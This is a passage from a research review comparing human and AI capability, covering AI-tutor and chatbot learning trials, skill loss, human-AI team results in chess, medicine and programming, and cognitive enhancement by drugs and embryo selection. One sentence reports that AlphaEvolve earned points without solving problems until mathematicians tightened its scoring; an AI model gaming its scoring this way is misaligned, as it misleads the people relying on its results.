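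Pupils who had won a place scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on a pencil-and-paper test at the end than those who had not. The test included questions about AI and computers, and the gain on English alone was 0.24. They also scored 0.21 higher on the school's own English exam, which covered far more than the six weeks of sessions. For comparison, De Simone and colleagues cite a review in which the median education trial in poorer countries raised scores by 0.10.

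The trial can't show how much of this came from the AI, because the programme offered up to 18 hours of extra English in a supervised room and the other pupils got no extra lessons. Only 64% of pupils with a place in the programme and 50% of those without one took the final test, so the two groups may no longer have been alike. De Simone and colleagues put the gain at one and a half to two years of ordinary schooling, but the figure is so large partly because the calculation assumes that these pupils learn very little in an ordinary year.

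### Trials of ordinary chatbots

Most people use a chatbot that will do the whole task if they ask, rather than a carefully designed tutor. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of such chatbots in three experiments with 1,222 people in total, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension.

In Liu and colleagues' first experiment, adults solved twelve fraction problems, either alone or with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave both groups three more problems. People who had used the AI got 57% of these right, against 74% for those who had worked alone, and they skipped nearly twice as many. The AI's true effect was probably smaller than this gap, because the researchers had excluded people who could not solve the easy problems, and anyone with the AI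 could pass that check by copying. They excluded 43 of the 163 people working alone but only 6 of the 191 with AI, so more weak participants remained in the AI group.

The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone before introducing the AI. The difference was then much smaller, 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. However, this effect came after only about ten minutes with a chatbot.

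To study learning at work, Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly assigned 52 programmers to write two short programs with or without an AI assistant. More than half had at least seven years' experience, but all were new to Trio, the software library they had to use, which lets a program do several things at once. After up to 35 minutes, they took a quiz without AI on reading code, finding errors and understanding the main ideas. Those who had used AI averaged 50%, against 67% for the others, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The AI users weren't clearly faster, partly because some spent a long time writing questions to the assistant.

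Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found instead that students who could use ChatGPT while studying did better on a test without it. They gave 211 undergraduates 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing or carbon capture, and write an essay about it. Half could use ChatGPT. On a test immediately afterwards, those students averaged 63.5%, against 56.3% for the others, a gain of 0.28 standard deviations, or about a third of one question on a five-question test. A week later they were still ahead by 0.21 standard deviations, though that result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

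Some of the immediate gain may reflect rule-breaking rather than learning. Students in the ChatGPT group were more likely to break the rules during the first test, and the gain falls to 0.15 without those who admitted it. Nobody broke the rules in the second session, which makes the later result more trustworthy on this point. In that session, the ChatGPT group also wrote somewhat better essays without AI than the students who had never had it.

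### Why hints help and answers harm

When people solve a problem alone, they make mistakes and have to work out what went wrong. Shen and Tamkin think this is why the programmers without AI learned more, since those programmers' code failed more often and they had to fix it themselves. A good hint leaves most of that work to the learner, while a complete answer removes it.

Students can also have less reason to study when a chatbot does their work. In Contractor and Reyes's model, a student divides her effort between reading and writing. She learns from both, and what she learns improves her essay. A chatbot that explains things helps her learn more from each minute of reading. But if the chatbot writes the essay, what she learns no longer affects it, so she has less reason to read or write.

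Suppose a student learns one fact a minute by reading alone and one and a half facts a minute when a chatbot explains the reading (the numbers are invented). In 30 minutes she learns 30 facts alone or 45 with the chatbot. But if the chatbot also writes her essay, and she therefore reads for only 15 minutes, she learns about 22, fewer than she would have learned alone.

This could explain why the trials of ordinary chatbots disagree. Contractor and Reyes told students that they would have to show what they had learned, and linked their payment to it. Liu and colleagues told participants that there was no penalty for wrong answers, and Shen and Tamkin told programmers to finish as fast as they could. People who want an answer quickly tend to ask for it, and those who expect a test have a reason to ask for an explanation.

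The results also vary with how people used the AI. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, programmers who asked it about concepts scored 65% or more on the quiz, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%, as InfoQ (2026) reports. Contractor and Reyes found that students who had ChatGPT write for them lost their advantage in essay quality within a week, while the other ChatGPT users stayed ahead. But only about 9% of the students who used ChatGPT, perhaps seven people, had it write for them.

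Participants chose how to use the AI in all these studies, so the differences may reflect the kind of people who chose each way. The second experiment by Liu and colleagues gives a good reason to be cautious:

| Use of the AI | Share of the AI group | Correct answers once it was gone |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly for answers | 61% | 65% |
| For hints or explanations | 27% | 76% |
| Not at all | 12% | 89% |
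| (People who never had access) | – | 77% |

People who had the AI and ignored it did better than people who never had it. Access to an AI they didn't use is unlikely to have improved their fractions, so they were probably more able or more determined to begin with, even though the groups had done about equally well on the easy problems at the start. If so, people who ask for answers may be less determined, and some of the gap would have existed without any AI. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, has the same problem. People who had chosen to ask for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't asked.

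The Turkish trial avoids this problem because pupils were randomly assigned the plain chatbot or the tutor. It is therefore the best evidence that withholding answers prevents harm. It is weaker evidence that hints produce gains, since pupils with the tutor did only as well as those who worked alone. However, the pupils who worked alone practised the same problems, while the comparison pupils in Nigeria had no extra sessions, so the Turkish tutor had less room to improve results.

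AI can do little of a surgical student's work, because the student has to make every movement. *Real-Time Intelligent Coaching Versus Human Expert Instruction in Surgical Skills Training* reviews three randomised trials with 281 medical students. In one trial an AI coach taught as well as a human expert, and in another the AI's students performed better than the expert's. The AI in these trials watches what the student does and comments on it.

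A better AI does not necessarily teach people more, because it can do more of their homework as well as explain more. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference in learning outcomes between studies that used GPT-4 and studies that used the weaker GPT-3.5. Both models are now old, and a meta-analysis can easily miss a modest difference. But if the result holds for newer systems, human learning will not speed up just because the machines improve.

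### Weeks and months later

Most of these experiments test people within minutes or days, too soon to know whether AI makes a lasting difference. André Barcaui waited longer in a 2025 trial with 120 undergraduates. Half could use ChatGPT freely while they studied a topic, and half used traditional methods. In a surprise test 45 days later, the ChatGPT group got 57.5% right and the others 68.5%, so unrestricted use did harm, as it had in the Turkish trial.

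*Do Gains from Generative AI–Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?* (Akgun and Toker, 2026) followed undergraduates for seven weeks. The students attempted problems with an AI that adapted to them before having ordinary instruction, and were then randomly assigned to different kinds of practice. Attempting the problems first could improve their initial understanding, but how much they kept depended on how the later practice was organised. Because everyone began with the AI session, the study compares ways of keeping a gain and can't show how much the AI added.

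Evidence from ordinary coursework covers a longer period but is less certain. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses records from an online mathematics course in which students study at home and later take supervised tests. Once chatbots became common, students took less time to finish problems that AI can solve, but only when unsupervised. They also remembered less of that material in later supervised tests without AI. The researchers did not observe who used AI, but it is hard to think of another change that would affect only these problems, and only when students were unsupervised. According to FutureEd, the working paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

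The largest unaided gain in these trials is probably from Harvard, where students learned about twice as much from a lesson, but the results cover only tests taken straight after each lesson. Among the longer programmes, De Simone and colleagues cite a gain of 0.36 standard deviations in mathematics for pupils in Ghana who used an AI tutor on a phone for an hour a week. In trials that compared students with and without AI and retested them later, the largest lasting gain was 0.21 standard deviations, which Contractor and Reyes found after one week.

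A gain of 0.21 standard deviations is equivalent to about 3 IQ points, or what the Flynn effect has historically added in a decade. But the students had learned more about one topic, such as carbon capture. The argument that successive generations of children will be more capable depends on gains in general reasoning, and none of these trials shows that AI produced any.

### Skills that adults already have

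Substitution could also weaken skills that people acquired long ago. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four centres in Poland introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the doctor's screen. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The 19 doctors were all experienced, and the later period covered only about three months.

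A fall of six percentage points matters to patients, but AI may not have caused it. Liu and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational. The patients in the second period could have been healthier, or the doctors busier. The centres also chose which patients to examine with AI, so the mix of cases left for doctors working alone may have changed. A fairer test would randomly assign doctors to use AI or not for several months and then compare how well they do without it.

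Experiments with other professionals have had mixed results. Contractor and Reyes cite a trial in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones, and another in which adults with less education kept some of their gains. Shen and Tamkin cite a study that compared AI to an "exoskeleton" for management consultants, who could do data science with AI but not after they lost access to it. Perhaps senior lawyers learn from an AI's draft because they know enough to recognize what is good in it. The consultants seem to have relied on the AI without learning from it, but they had no data science skills beforehand that it could have weakened.

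*Your Brain on ChatGPT*, a 2025 preprint by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab, received far more attention than any of these. They asked 54 people to write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no help, and recorded their brain activity with electrodes on the scalp. Activity in different parts of the brain was least coordinated in the ChatGPT group. After the first essay, 15 of the 18 people in that group could not correctly quote a sentence from it, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups.

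This result about memory for the essay is striking, but people can't be expected to quote text they didn't write. Lower coordination may only mean that the task was easier, as arithmetic is with a calculator. Months later, some participants swapped conditions, and the former ChatGPT users still showed weaker coordination when writing alone. But only 18 people returned for that session, and the study did not measure whether their reasoning had got worse.

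Terziyan and colleagues nevertheless describe a "clear trajectory of human cognitive degradation", with AI pulling ahead as people decline. They cite surveys in which frequent AI users do worse on tests of critical thinking. But people who find such thinking difficult have more reason to use AI, so the surveys can't show whether the AI use or the difficulty came first. They concede elsewhere that only observation over many years could settle the matter.

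Older people who use digital technology, however, tend to show less cognitive decline. In 2025 Jared Benge and Michael Scullin combined 57 studies of more than 411,000 adults, with an average age of about 69. Those who used computers, smartphones or the internet had 58% lower odds of cognitive impairment, and their abilities declined more slowly. The association remained after the researchers accounted for education, income and health. But people whose memory is failing often give up their computers, which probably explains some of the association. Most of the studies also predate chatbots.

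If technology does protect older people, the effort of learning to use it may be part of the reason. In 2016 Micaela Chan and colleagues reported on 18 older adults who spent about 15 hours a week for three months learning to use a tablet computer. Their memory for events and speed at simple mental tasks improved more than those of people who spent the time socialising or doing undemanding activities at home. The tablet users were beginners who had to master a new and fairly confusing device, an effort that someone who has used a tablet since the age of two does not have to make.

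## What people and AI systems achieve together

People who work with an AI system usually do better than they would alone. This doesn't show whether people are keeping up with machines, because the AI system might have done even better without them.

### Three comparisons

In an invented example, a doctor diagnoses 70% of a set of cases correctly, an AI system diagnoses 80%, and the doctor gets 75% when she can consult the AI. Together they do five percentage points better than the doctor alone but five points worse than the AI alone. Researchers who tested only the doctor, with and without the AI, would report an improvement and miss that the AI does better by itself.

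When a person and an AI system together do better than the person alone, researchers call it augmentation, which shows only that the AI is useful. If the team does better than the AI alone, the person is adding something. But a doctor who is better than the AI can pass that test by ignoring the AI, so the strictest test is whether the team does better than the better partner alone, which researchers call synergy.

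Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe an experiment that produced both outcomes. People saw a hotel review or a photograph of a bird, along with an AI's answer, and then gave their own:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

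With the reviews, people did 14 points better than they would have alone, but 4 points worse than if they had copied the AI, because they changed more of its correct answers to wrong ones than the reverse. If people and the AI made their mistakes independently, at least one of them would have been right about 88% of the reviews, leaving plenty of room for the combination to beat either alone. But people couldn't tell when to believe the AI. With birds they mostly could, and Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that being good at a task also makes people good at judging when to trust their own answer.

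### Chess with a computer partner

Chess has the longest record of people and computers playing as teams. In 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played a match of what he called "advanced chess" against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov, in which each player could consult a computer during the game. They drew 3–3. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, and he thought the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculation.

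In 2005 an online "freestyle" chess tournament allowed any combination of people and machines. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with ordinary computers, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. They were much weaker players than the grandmasters but very good at using several chess engines (programs that choose moves). The result became a favourite example for people who believe a human with a machine will always beat a machine alone.

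The engines then improved. According to *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026), a study of how stronger engines affected chess, AlphaZero beat Stockfish, the leading engine, in a 100-game match in 2017, winning 28 games and drawing 72. AlphaZero used a neural network to evaluate positions. Stockfish 12, a free program that runs on a laptop, adopted the same general idea and gained about 130 points on the rating scale for engines. A player with that advantage should score about 68% against the weaker one. Engines were already far stronger than people by then, but players had still sometimes doubted how well engines judged slow, blocked positions, and after Stockfish 12 they had little reason to.

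In a 2017 freestyle tournament, an engine playing without human help finished first and the best mixed team came third. This result compares teams with a machine directly, but one tournament is not much evidence.

Correspondence chess provides far more games. Players have days to think about each move and may use any engine they like, so nearly every game is between two teams of a human and an engine. Figures from CCLA, an American correspondence chess league, show that draws rose from 75% of games in the 25th world championship final to 93% in the 30th. They fell to 87.5% in the 32nd, which ended in 2022, largely because one player lost 13 of his 16 games. *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022), in The Spectator Australia, leaves out that player's forfeits and a win that came from a clerical error, and counts one ordinary win in the other 120 games. The correspondence grandmaster Nickel (2025),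 in *Not all draws are the same*, puts draws at around 98% in many tournaments. He has organised a tournament to test a scoring system that distinguishes different kinds of draw.

Jon Edwards won that 32nd final. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) recalls that he could once beat opponents by doing more research than they did. In one game, a book and the engines of the time recommended castling, which won a pawn but led to an ending that the other side could hold to a draw. Edwards instead found a rook move that led to a winning ending too far ahead for the engines to calculate.

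By the world final, that kind of advantage had almost disappeared. Edwards tried to beat one opponent with a very slow plan, and needed 37 moves just to get him to advance a pawn two squares from its starting position. The rest of the plan would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules allow a draw after 50. So he tried something else, but the game still ended in a draw. Edwards thinks slow manoeuvring like this may be the main hope left for human players.

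Draws between chess teams of people and computers do not prove that the people contribute nothing. Chess is probably a draw if both sides play perfectly, so two nearly perfect teams will draw whether or not the people help. The people may still improve some moves, but no longer enough to change the result.

*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, argues that mixed chess is neither a simple success nor a failure, because people and engines complemented each other in different ways at different times. At first, engines checked tactics while people supplied strategy. This fairly describes the early years, when people who had lost their advantage in calculation could still win by managing engines well. But each new human role lasted only until engines improved enough to make it unnecessary.

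### The average of many experiments

In a 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues examined whether the same thing happens outside chess. They looked for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone and the two together. From 5,126 papers they kept 74, which contained 106 experiments and 370 results. To compare results across different tasks, they expressed each difference in performance in standard deviations.

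On average, the teams did 0.64 better than people alone but 0.23 worse than the better partner. The average concealed a large split:

- Where people were the stronger partner, the team did 0.46 better than people alone.
- Where the AI was stronger, the team did 0.54 worse than the AI alone.

The birds and the hotel reviews showed the same pattern. It weakens the hope that partnership will keep people ahead, because teams did worse than the machine alone on tasks where machines had already overtaken people. If machines keep improving and people don't, more tasks will fall into that group. The meta-analysis compares different tasks rather than one task over time, but in chess, teams of people and machines seem to have lost their advantage as the machines improved.

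People made the final decision in more than 95% of these systems, which may be part of the problem. A team that let the AI decide wherever it was clearly better should do at least as well as the AI. Only three experiments divided the work in advance. Their teams did better on average than either partner alone, but the result was far too uncertain to rely on. Teams seemed to do better at creating things, such as texts or images, than at choosing between fixed options. But about 85% of the results concerned choices, and the average gain over the better partner in creative tasks could easily have been due to chance.

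The meta-analysis also leaves out tasks that neither people nor AI can do alone, because researchers need a score for the person working alone to compare with the team's. Prescott's case for counting people and their tools together rests largely on such achievements. For example, astronomers need software to process a billion images, and the software depends on people to build the telescope that takes them.

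Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. They found 420 papers with 1,955 results, and the averages were similar:

| Comparison | Mostly older AI (2024 analysis) | Generative AI (2026 analysis) |
|---|---|---|
| Team against the person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

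The margins of error overlap and the experiments differ, so the larger loss in the second row does not show that teams are getting worse. Without the outlying experiments, the loss for generative AI shrinks to 0.20. Only 171 of the 1,955 results came with a score for the AI alone, so more than nine-tenths of the results can show that AI helps people but not whether adding a person improves on the AI alone.

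In the new analysis, teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. This is encouraging, but the researchers who divided the work may also have chosen tasks that were easy to divide.

AI agents carried out the 2026 search, read the papers and extracted the numbers, while Vaccaro and colleagues wrote the rules and checked 30 papers at each stage. They describe those checks as too small for a formal test of reliability. An AI from another company rechecked samples and agreed with 83% of the decisions about which papers to include after a full reading. It attributed the disagreements to papers whose full text it couldn't get.

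### Doctors, forecasters, mathematicians and persuaders

Medicine has some of the clearest results. In 2024 Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 American doctors difficult cases to diagnose, and allowed half of them to use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and the others 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. The doctors gained almost nothing from GPT-4, even though it scored about 92% on this written test by itself.

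In 2025 the same group tested 92 doctors on treatment decisions. This time GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 percentage points, to about the level it reached alone, so there was augmentation but no sign of synergy. Both trials used written cases, so the doctors didn't have to examine a patient or decide which of the patient's remarks mattered.

A large Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, whose detection results appeared in 2025, divided the work between an AI and radiologists. The AI rated each scan's risk, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas. Radiologists found 29% more cancers and did 44% less reading than under the usual system, in which two of them read every scan. The trial did not test the AI without radiologists, so it can't show how much they added. But the gain came in ordinary clinical work with more than 100,000 women,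 which makes it more useful evidence than most laboratory results.

In a forecasting study published in 2025, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues gave 991 people questions about future events. Those who could consult a capable chatbot made forecasts about a quarter more accurate than those with a weaker one that gave no predictions. Surprisingly, a version told to be overconfident helped nearly as much as one told to reason carefully. Perhaps people benefited from thinking through their answers with an adviser, even a bad one. The study mainly compared groups of people, so it shows only augmentation.

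The division of labour is easier to see in mathematics. In 2025 the mathematician Terence Tao and three colleagues tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that writes and improves computer programs, on 67 problems. It matched the best known answer to most of them and improved on several. The mathematicians chose the problems and wrote the programs that scored its attempts. They also had to tighten the scoring when AlphaEvolve found ways to earn points without solving the problem. This doesn't rule out that a machine could have chosen good problems or checked the answers.

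The better-known experiments on persuasion have people compete with machines rather than work with them. Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate online with another person or with GPT-4. When GPT-4 was given a few facts about its opponent, such as age and politics, it was the more persuasive debater 64% of the time, excluding ties. A person might be more persuasive using GPT-4's arguments, but the experiment can't show whether the two together would be more persuasive than GPT-4 alone.

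### More code and fewer finished programs

Companies have adopted AI furthest in programming, where the records are unusually detailed. Programmers submit a change to a shared program as a pull request, which a colleague usually reviews before it is added. In June 2025, a software company with several hundred engineers set out to double the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

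The company reached its target after ten months, when the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2. Not all of the increase came from AI. By comparing each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of colleagues in the same month, He and colleagues estimate that AI increased output by 46%. Two stricter methods gave statistically uncertain increases of less than 20%, though He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with practice.

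The number of pull requests across the company tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each had about twice as much to review. The company increasingly left the job to machines:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review by AI | 19% | 84% |

The share of changes that developers later undid did not rise, so the missing human reviews may not have been preventing many mistakes, at least of the kind people notice quickly. But this measure is a poor guide to whether code that works today will be hard to maintain in five years.

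Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, looked at what happens further along. They tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. With all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work by themselves, output increased by these multiples:

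| Measure | Output with AI, as a multiple of output without it |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 |

A seventeenfold increase in code led to only 30% more finished versions. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces. They found more new apps in most of them since mid-2025, but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet. The exact figures are uncertain because developers chose whether to use AI, but differences between those who did and those who didn't can less easily explain why the gains shrink from one stage to the next.

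AI tools don't help everyone. A randomised trial in 2025 by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI on projects they knew well. The trial used tools from early 2025, which are now well out of date. A study by He and colleagues at their company found that AI clearly raised output in newer projects but had no clear effect in those that began before 2022.

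### The bottleneck formula

Suppose a person takes ten days to finish a project. They spend two days deciding what to build and checking the result, and eight writing code. An AI that writes code ten times as fast would cut the eight days to 0.8. The person's two days stay the same, so the project would take 2.8 days, about 3.6 times as fast as before.

In general, if a share *h* of the work stays at human speed and the rest runs *m* times faster, the total speed-up is:

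speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/m)

The denominator is the time the project now takes, as a share of the time it took before. As *m* grows, the machine's part shrinks towards zero, but *h* stays the same, so the speed-up can never exceed 1/*h*, which is 5 if people do a fifth of the work. This is Amdahl's law, named after Gene Amdahl, who in 1967 applied similar reasoning to computers with many processors.

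| Speed of the machine's part | Speed-up if people do 20% of the work | Speed-up if people do 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 10 times | 3.6 | 5.3 |
| 100 times | 4.8 | 9.2 |
| Unlimited | 5 | 10 |

The formula also works in reverse. If AI made coding 2.8 times as fast, matching the increase in commits, and finished releases came out only 1.3 times as fast, then about 64% of the work of making a release was still done at human speed. This estimate is rough because it assumes that every release takes the same mix of work as before. Demirer and colleagues use a more flexible model, but also conclude that extra code is a poor substitute for human effort at the later stages.

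The formula could be read to mean that people slow the machine down. In the ten-day project, doubling the AI's speed from ten times to twenty raises the total speed-up only from 3.6 to 4.2. Giving the AI half of the person's work instead raises it to 5.3. The faster the machines get, the more a company gains by removing people from the process, as the software company partly did with its code reviews. The same reasoning would apply to automated AI research.

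On the other reading, people remain necessary, and their abilities matter more than before. If the person in the example learned to decide and check twice as fast, the project would take 1.8 days, a speed-up of about 5.6, which is slightly better than giving half her work to the AI. This is a good argument for investing in human ability even when machines are far faster. Unfortunately, that training may take years, while a company can drop its human review requirement in an afternoon.

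The formula can't show which reading is right, because it counts only time. A person who catches a fatal mistake and a person who signs a form without reading it both add to *h*. To tell them apart, somebody has to let the machine do the job alone and compare the results.

### Where people still contribute

Lists of things that only people can do tend to go out of date. *The Evolutionary Framework for Human-Machine Alignment* (2024), a preprint on how people and AI might develop together, notes that such lists often include empathy, creativity and intuition, then cites research in which AI models outperformed people on tests of emotional intelligence. Four human contributions still look plausible, but the evidence for them varies widely.

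People still choose most of the goals. An executive decided that the software company should double its output, and mathematicians chose the problems for AlphaEvolve. But researchers set the task in nearly all these experiments, so the results can't show whether a machine would have picked a better one. Judging a machine's choice would probably also require asking people what they wanted. That may give people a lasting role, but it wouldn't mean they are more intelligent than machines.

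People's best-studied contribution is judging the AI's results, and the evidence on whether this helps is mixed. People improved on the AI's answers about birds but made its answers about hotel reviews worse. On written medical cases, doctors with GPT-4 did no better than GPT-4 alone. Human judgement seems to help most where people are still better than the AI at the task. A reviewer who has let an AI do that task for years may lose the skill needed to check its work.

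The evidence that people have an advantage in physical action comes mostly from everyday observation. People still do most nursing and plumbing, and someone had to position the women in the Swedish trial for their scans. But most experiments on people and AI take place at a screen, so they hardly test this advantage. The advantage also requires robots to remain clumsy or expensive, which depends on engineering rather than human intelligence.

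Trust is a different reason to involve a person, because the person doesn't have to improve the result. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports a survey in which most reviewers of AI-written code expected a different kind of communication when a change came from an AI. Only five optional comments addressed why, and they suggested that communication changed most when nobody seemed accountable for a submission or when the submission merely repeated an AI's output. A patient may likewise want a doctor to take responsibility for a diagnosis, even if the doctor only agrees with the machine. The survey is limited evidence that people want someone to be accountable now, and it doesn't show whether they will still insist on this after using reliable machines for twenty years.

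## Drugs, embryo selection, gene editing and brain implants

If human judgement limits what people and AI systems achieve together, changing the brain might raise that limit faster than better schooling would. Vinge's four routes to a singularity included biological improvement and close links between people and computers. The proposed methods range from pills that work within hours to genetic changes whose first beneficiaries would start work in the 2050s.

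### Stimulants in healthy adults

Healthy people who want to think better most often try three prescription stimulants: modafinil, which treats narcolepsy, and methylphenidate (Ritalin) and dextroamphetamine, which treat attention deficit disorder. Roberts, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?*, combined 47 studies that tested rested, healthy adults after a dose of one of these drugs or a placebo. They measured the gains in standard deviations:

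| Drug | Overall gain | Where the gain was clearest |
|---|---|---|
| Methylphenidate | 0.21 | Recall (0.43), sustained attention (0.42), holding back a response (0.27) |
| Modafinil | 0.12 | Updating what one is holding in memory (0.28) |
| Dextroamphetamine | None detected | – |

*The Efficacy of Modafinil as a Cognitive Enhancer* (2019) gives a similar figure for modafinil, 0.10 across 19 trials. On the IQ scale, 0.21 standard deviations would be about 3 points and 0.12 about 2. But these are gains on short laboratory tasks after a single dose, so there is no reason to expect them to last once the drug wears off. The drugs do more for sleep-deprived people, which may matter to a surgeon on a night shift.

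Better recall and attention don't necessarily help with harder problems. Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, asked 40 people to fill a knapsack of limited capacity with the most valuable combination of items. Each person did this in separate sessions on each of the three drugs and on a placebo. They found the best combination about half the time, and the drugs made no clear difference. On methylphenidate, they spent about half a minute longer on each attempt. Across the three drugs, their final selections were worth very slightly less and their moves were more random.

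People who gained more value per move than average on the placebo tended to do worse than average on a drug, and vice versa. If that holds outside the laboratory, stimulants would be least useful to people already best at solving problems, who presumably include most researchers.

Students don't seem to gain much either. Sambeth, Toth and Blokland (2025), in *Methylphenidate (Ritalin) does not improve exam performance in an experimental setting*, had 75 students study four short texts and sit an exam on them the next day. Those who took only placebos averaged 6.4 out of 10, those who took the drug before studying 6.6, and those who took it before the exam 7.0. Differences of this size could easily be due to chance, but with only about 25 students in each group, the trial can't rule out a modest benefit.

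### The expected gain from choosing an embryo

In IVF, doctors fertilise eggs outside the body and usually end up with several embryos, of which they transfer one. Parents can choose it with the help of a polygenic score, which adds up the estimated effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait. The expected gain in IQ follows from three facts:

1. If a score predicts a share *R²* of the variation in IQ, the predicted IQs of a whole population have a standard deviation of 15√*R²*.
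2. Embryos from the same couple differ less than strangers do. On average, about half of the variation in the score lies within families, so the standard deviation among one couple's embryos is 15√(*R²*/2).
3. The highest of *n* random draws from a bell curve lies, on average, *z* standard deviations above the mean. For ten draws, *z* is about 1.54.

Multiplying these gives:

expected gain = *z* × 15 × √(*R²*/2)

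With ten embryos and a score that predicts 10% of the variation, the gain is 1.54 × 15 × √0.05, or about 5 points. Other combinations give these gains in IQ points:

| Embryos | *R²* = 5% | *R²* = 10% | *R²* = 20% | *R²* = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 5.5 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 5.2 | 7.3 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 5.9 | 8.4 | 11.9 | 18.8 |

The returns from embryo selection diminish quickly. The genetic score used to rank embryos has to become four times as accurate to double the gain, and choosing from a hundred embryos instead of ten increases the gain by only about 60%.

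Most of the disagreement over embryo selection is about *R²*. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) estimated a gain of 11.5 IQ points from selecting the best of ten embryos and 18.8 from the best of a hundred, which match the last column. They were in effect assuming a score that predicts half of all variation in IQ. In *Screening human embryos for polygenic traits has limited utility*, Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019) simulated selection with the scores available at the time and found a gain of about 2.5 points. A news report reposted by the Genetic Literacy Project gives their result for ten embryos as about 3.

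Companies now promise more than that. According to *How to Make Superbabies*, a post on an internet forum, a service from the company Heliospect could add about 3 to 7 points. A reader's comment in Aporia Magazine reports that the online calculator of another company, Herasight, showed a gain of about 7 points for the best of ten embryos. By the formula, a gain of 7 points requires a score that predicts about 18% of the variation. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a critical essay, puts the accuracy of an existing IQ score at 4.9%. It calculates that selecting from ten embryos could add at most 6 points, even with the best score that this kind of genetic study could ever produce. Another essay, *Embryo selection*, puts the ceiling at 9 points.

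A score can also look more accurate than it is. Some variants are correlated with high IQ because they are common in families that are well off or well educated for other reasons. These variants help a score predict differences in IQ between strangers, but they don't help parents choose between embryos that will grow up in the same home. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, which compares the companies' claims, explains that the companies therefore need to test their scores on siblings. If a score's effect between siblings were only 70% of its effect between strangers, the gain of 5.2 points would shrink to 3.6.

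The best embryo may also fail to implant. At an *R²* of 10%, the second-best of ten would give an expected gain of only 3.4 points, and the third-best 2.2.

Even a real gain of 5 IQ points would be hard for parents to notice, since two full siblings typically differ by about 12. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* reports that in large families, the child with the highest genetic score for height was usually not the tallest. Genetic scores predict height much better than they predict IQ.

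### From one baby to a whole generation

IVF accounts for roughly one in forty American births. If all those babies gained 5 IQ points, the average for everyone born that year would rise by about an eighth of a point. The Flynn effect used to add that much in about five months. Selecting embryos by predicted IQ is legal in the United States but not in Britain.

The effect on science could be large even if the average gain is small, because a small shift in a bell curve greatly changes its extremes. If a whole generation gained 5 IQ points, the share of people scoring above 145 on today's scale would nearly triple, from about 1 in 740 to 1 in 260. But this would require almost all parents to use IVF, which is expensive and physically hard on women. Any benefit to science would also take decades, since a baby born in 2027 is unlikely to finish a doctorate before the mid-2050s.

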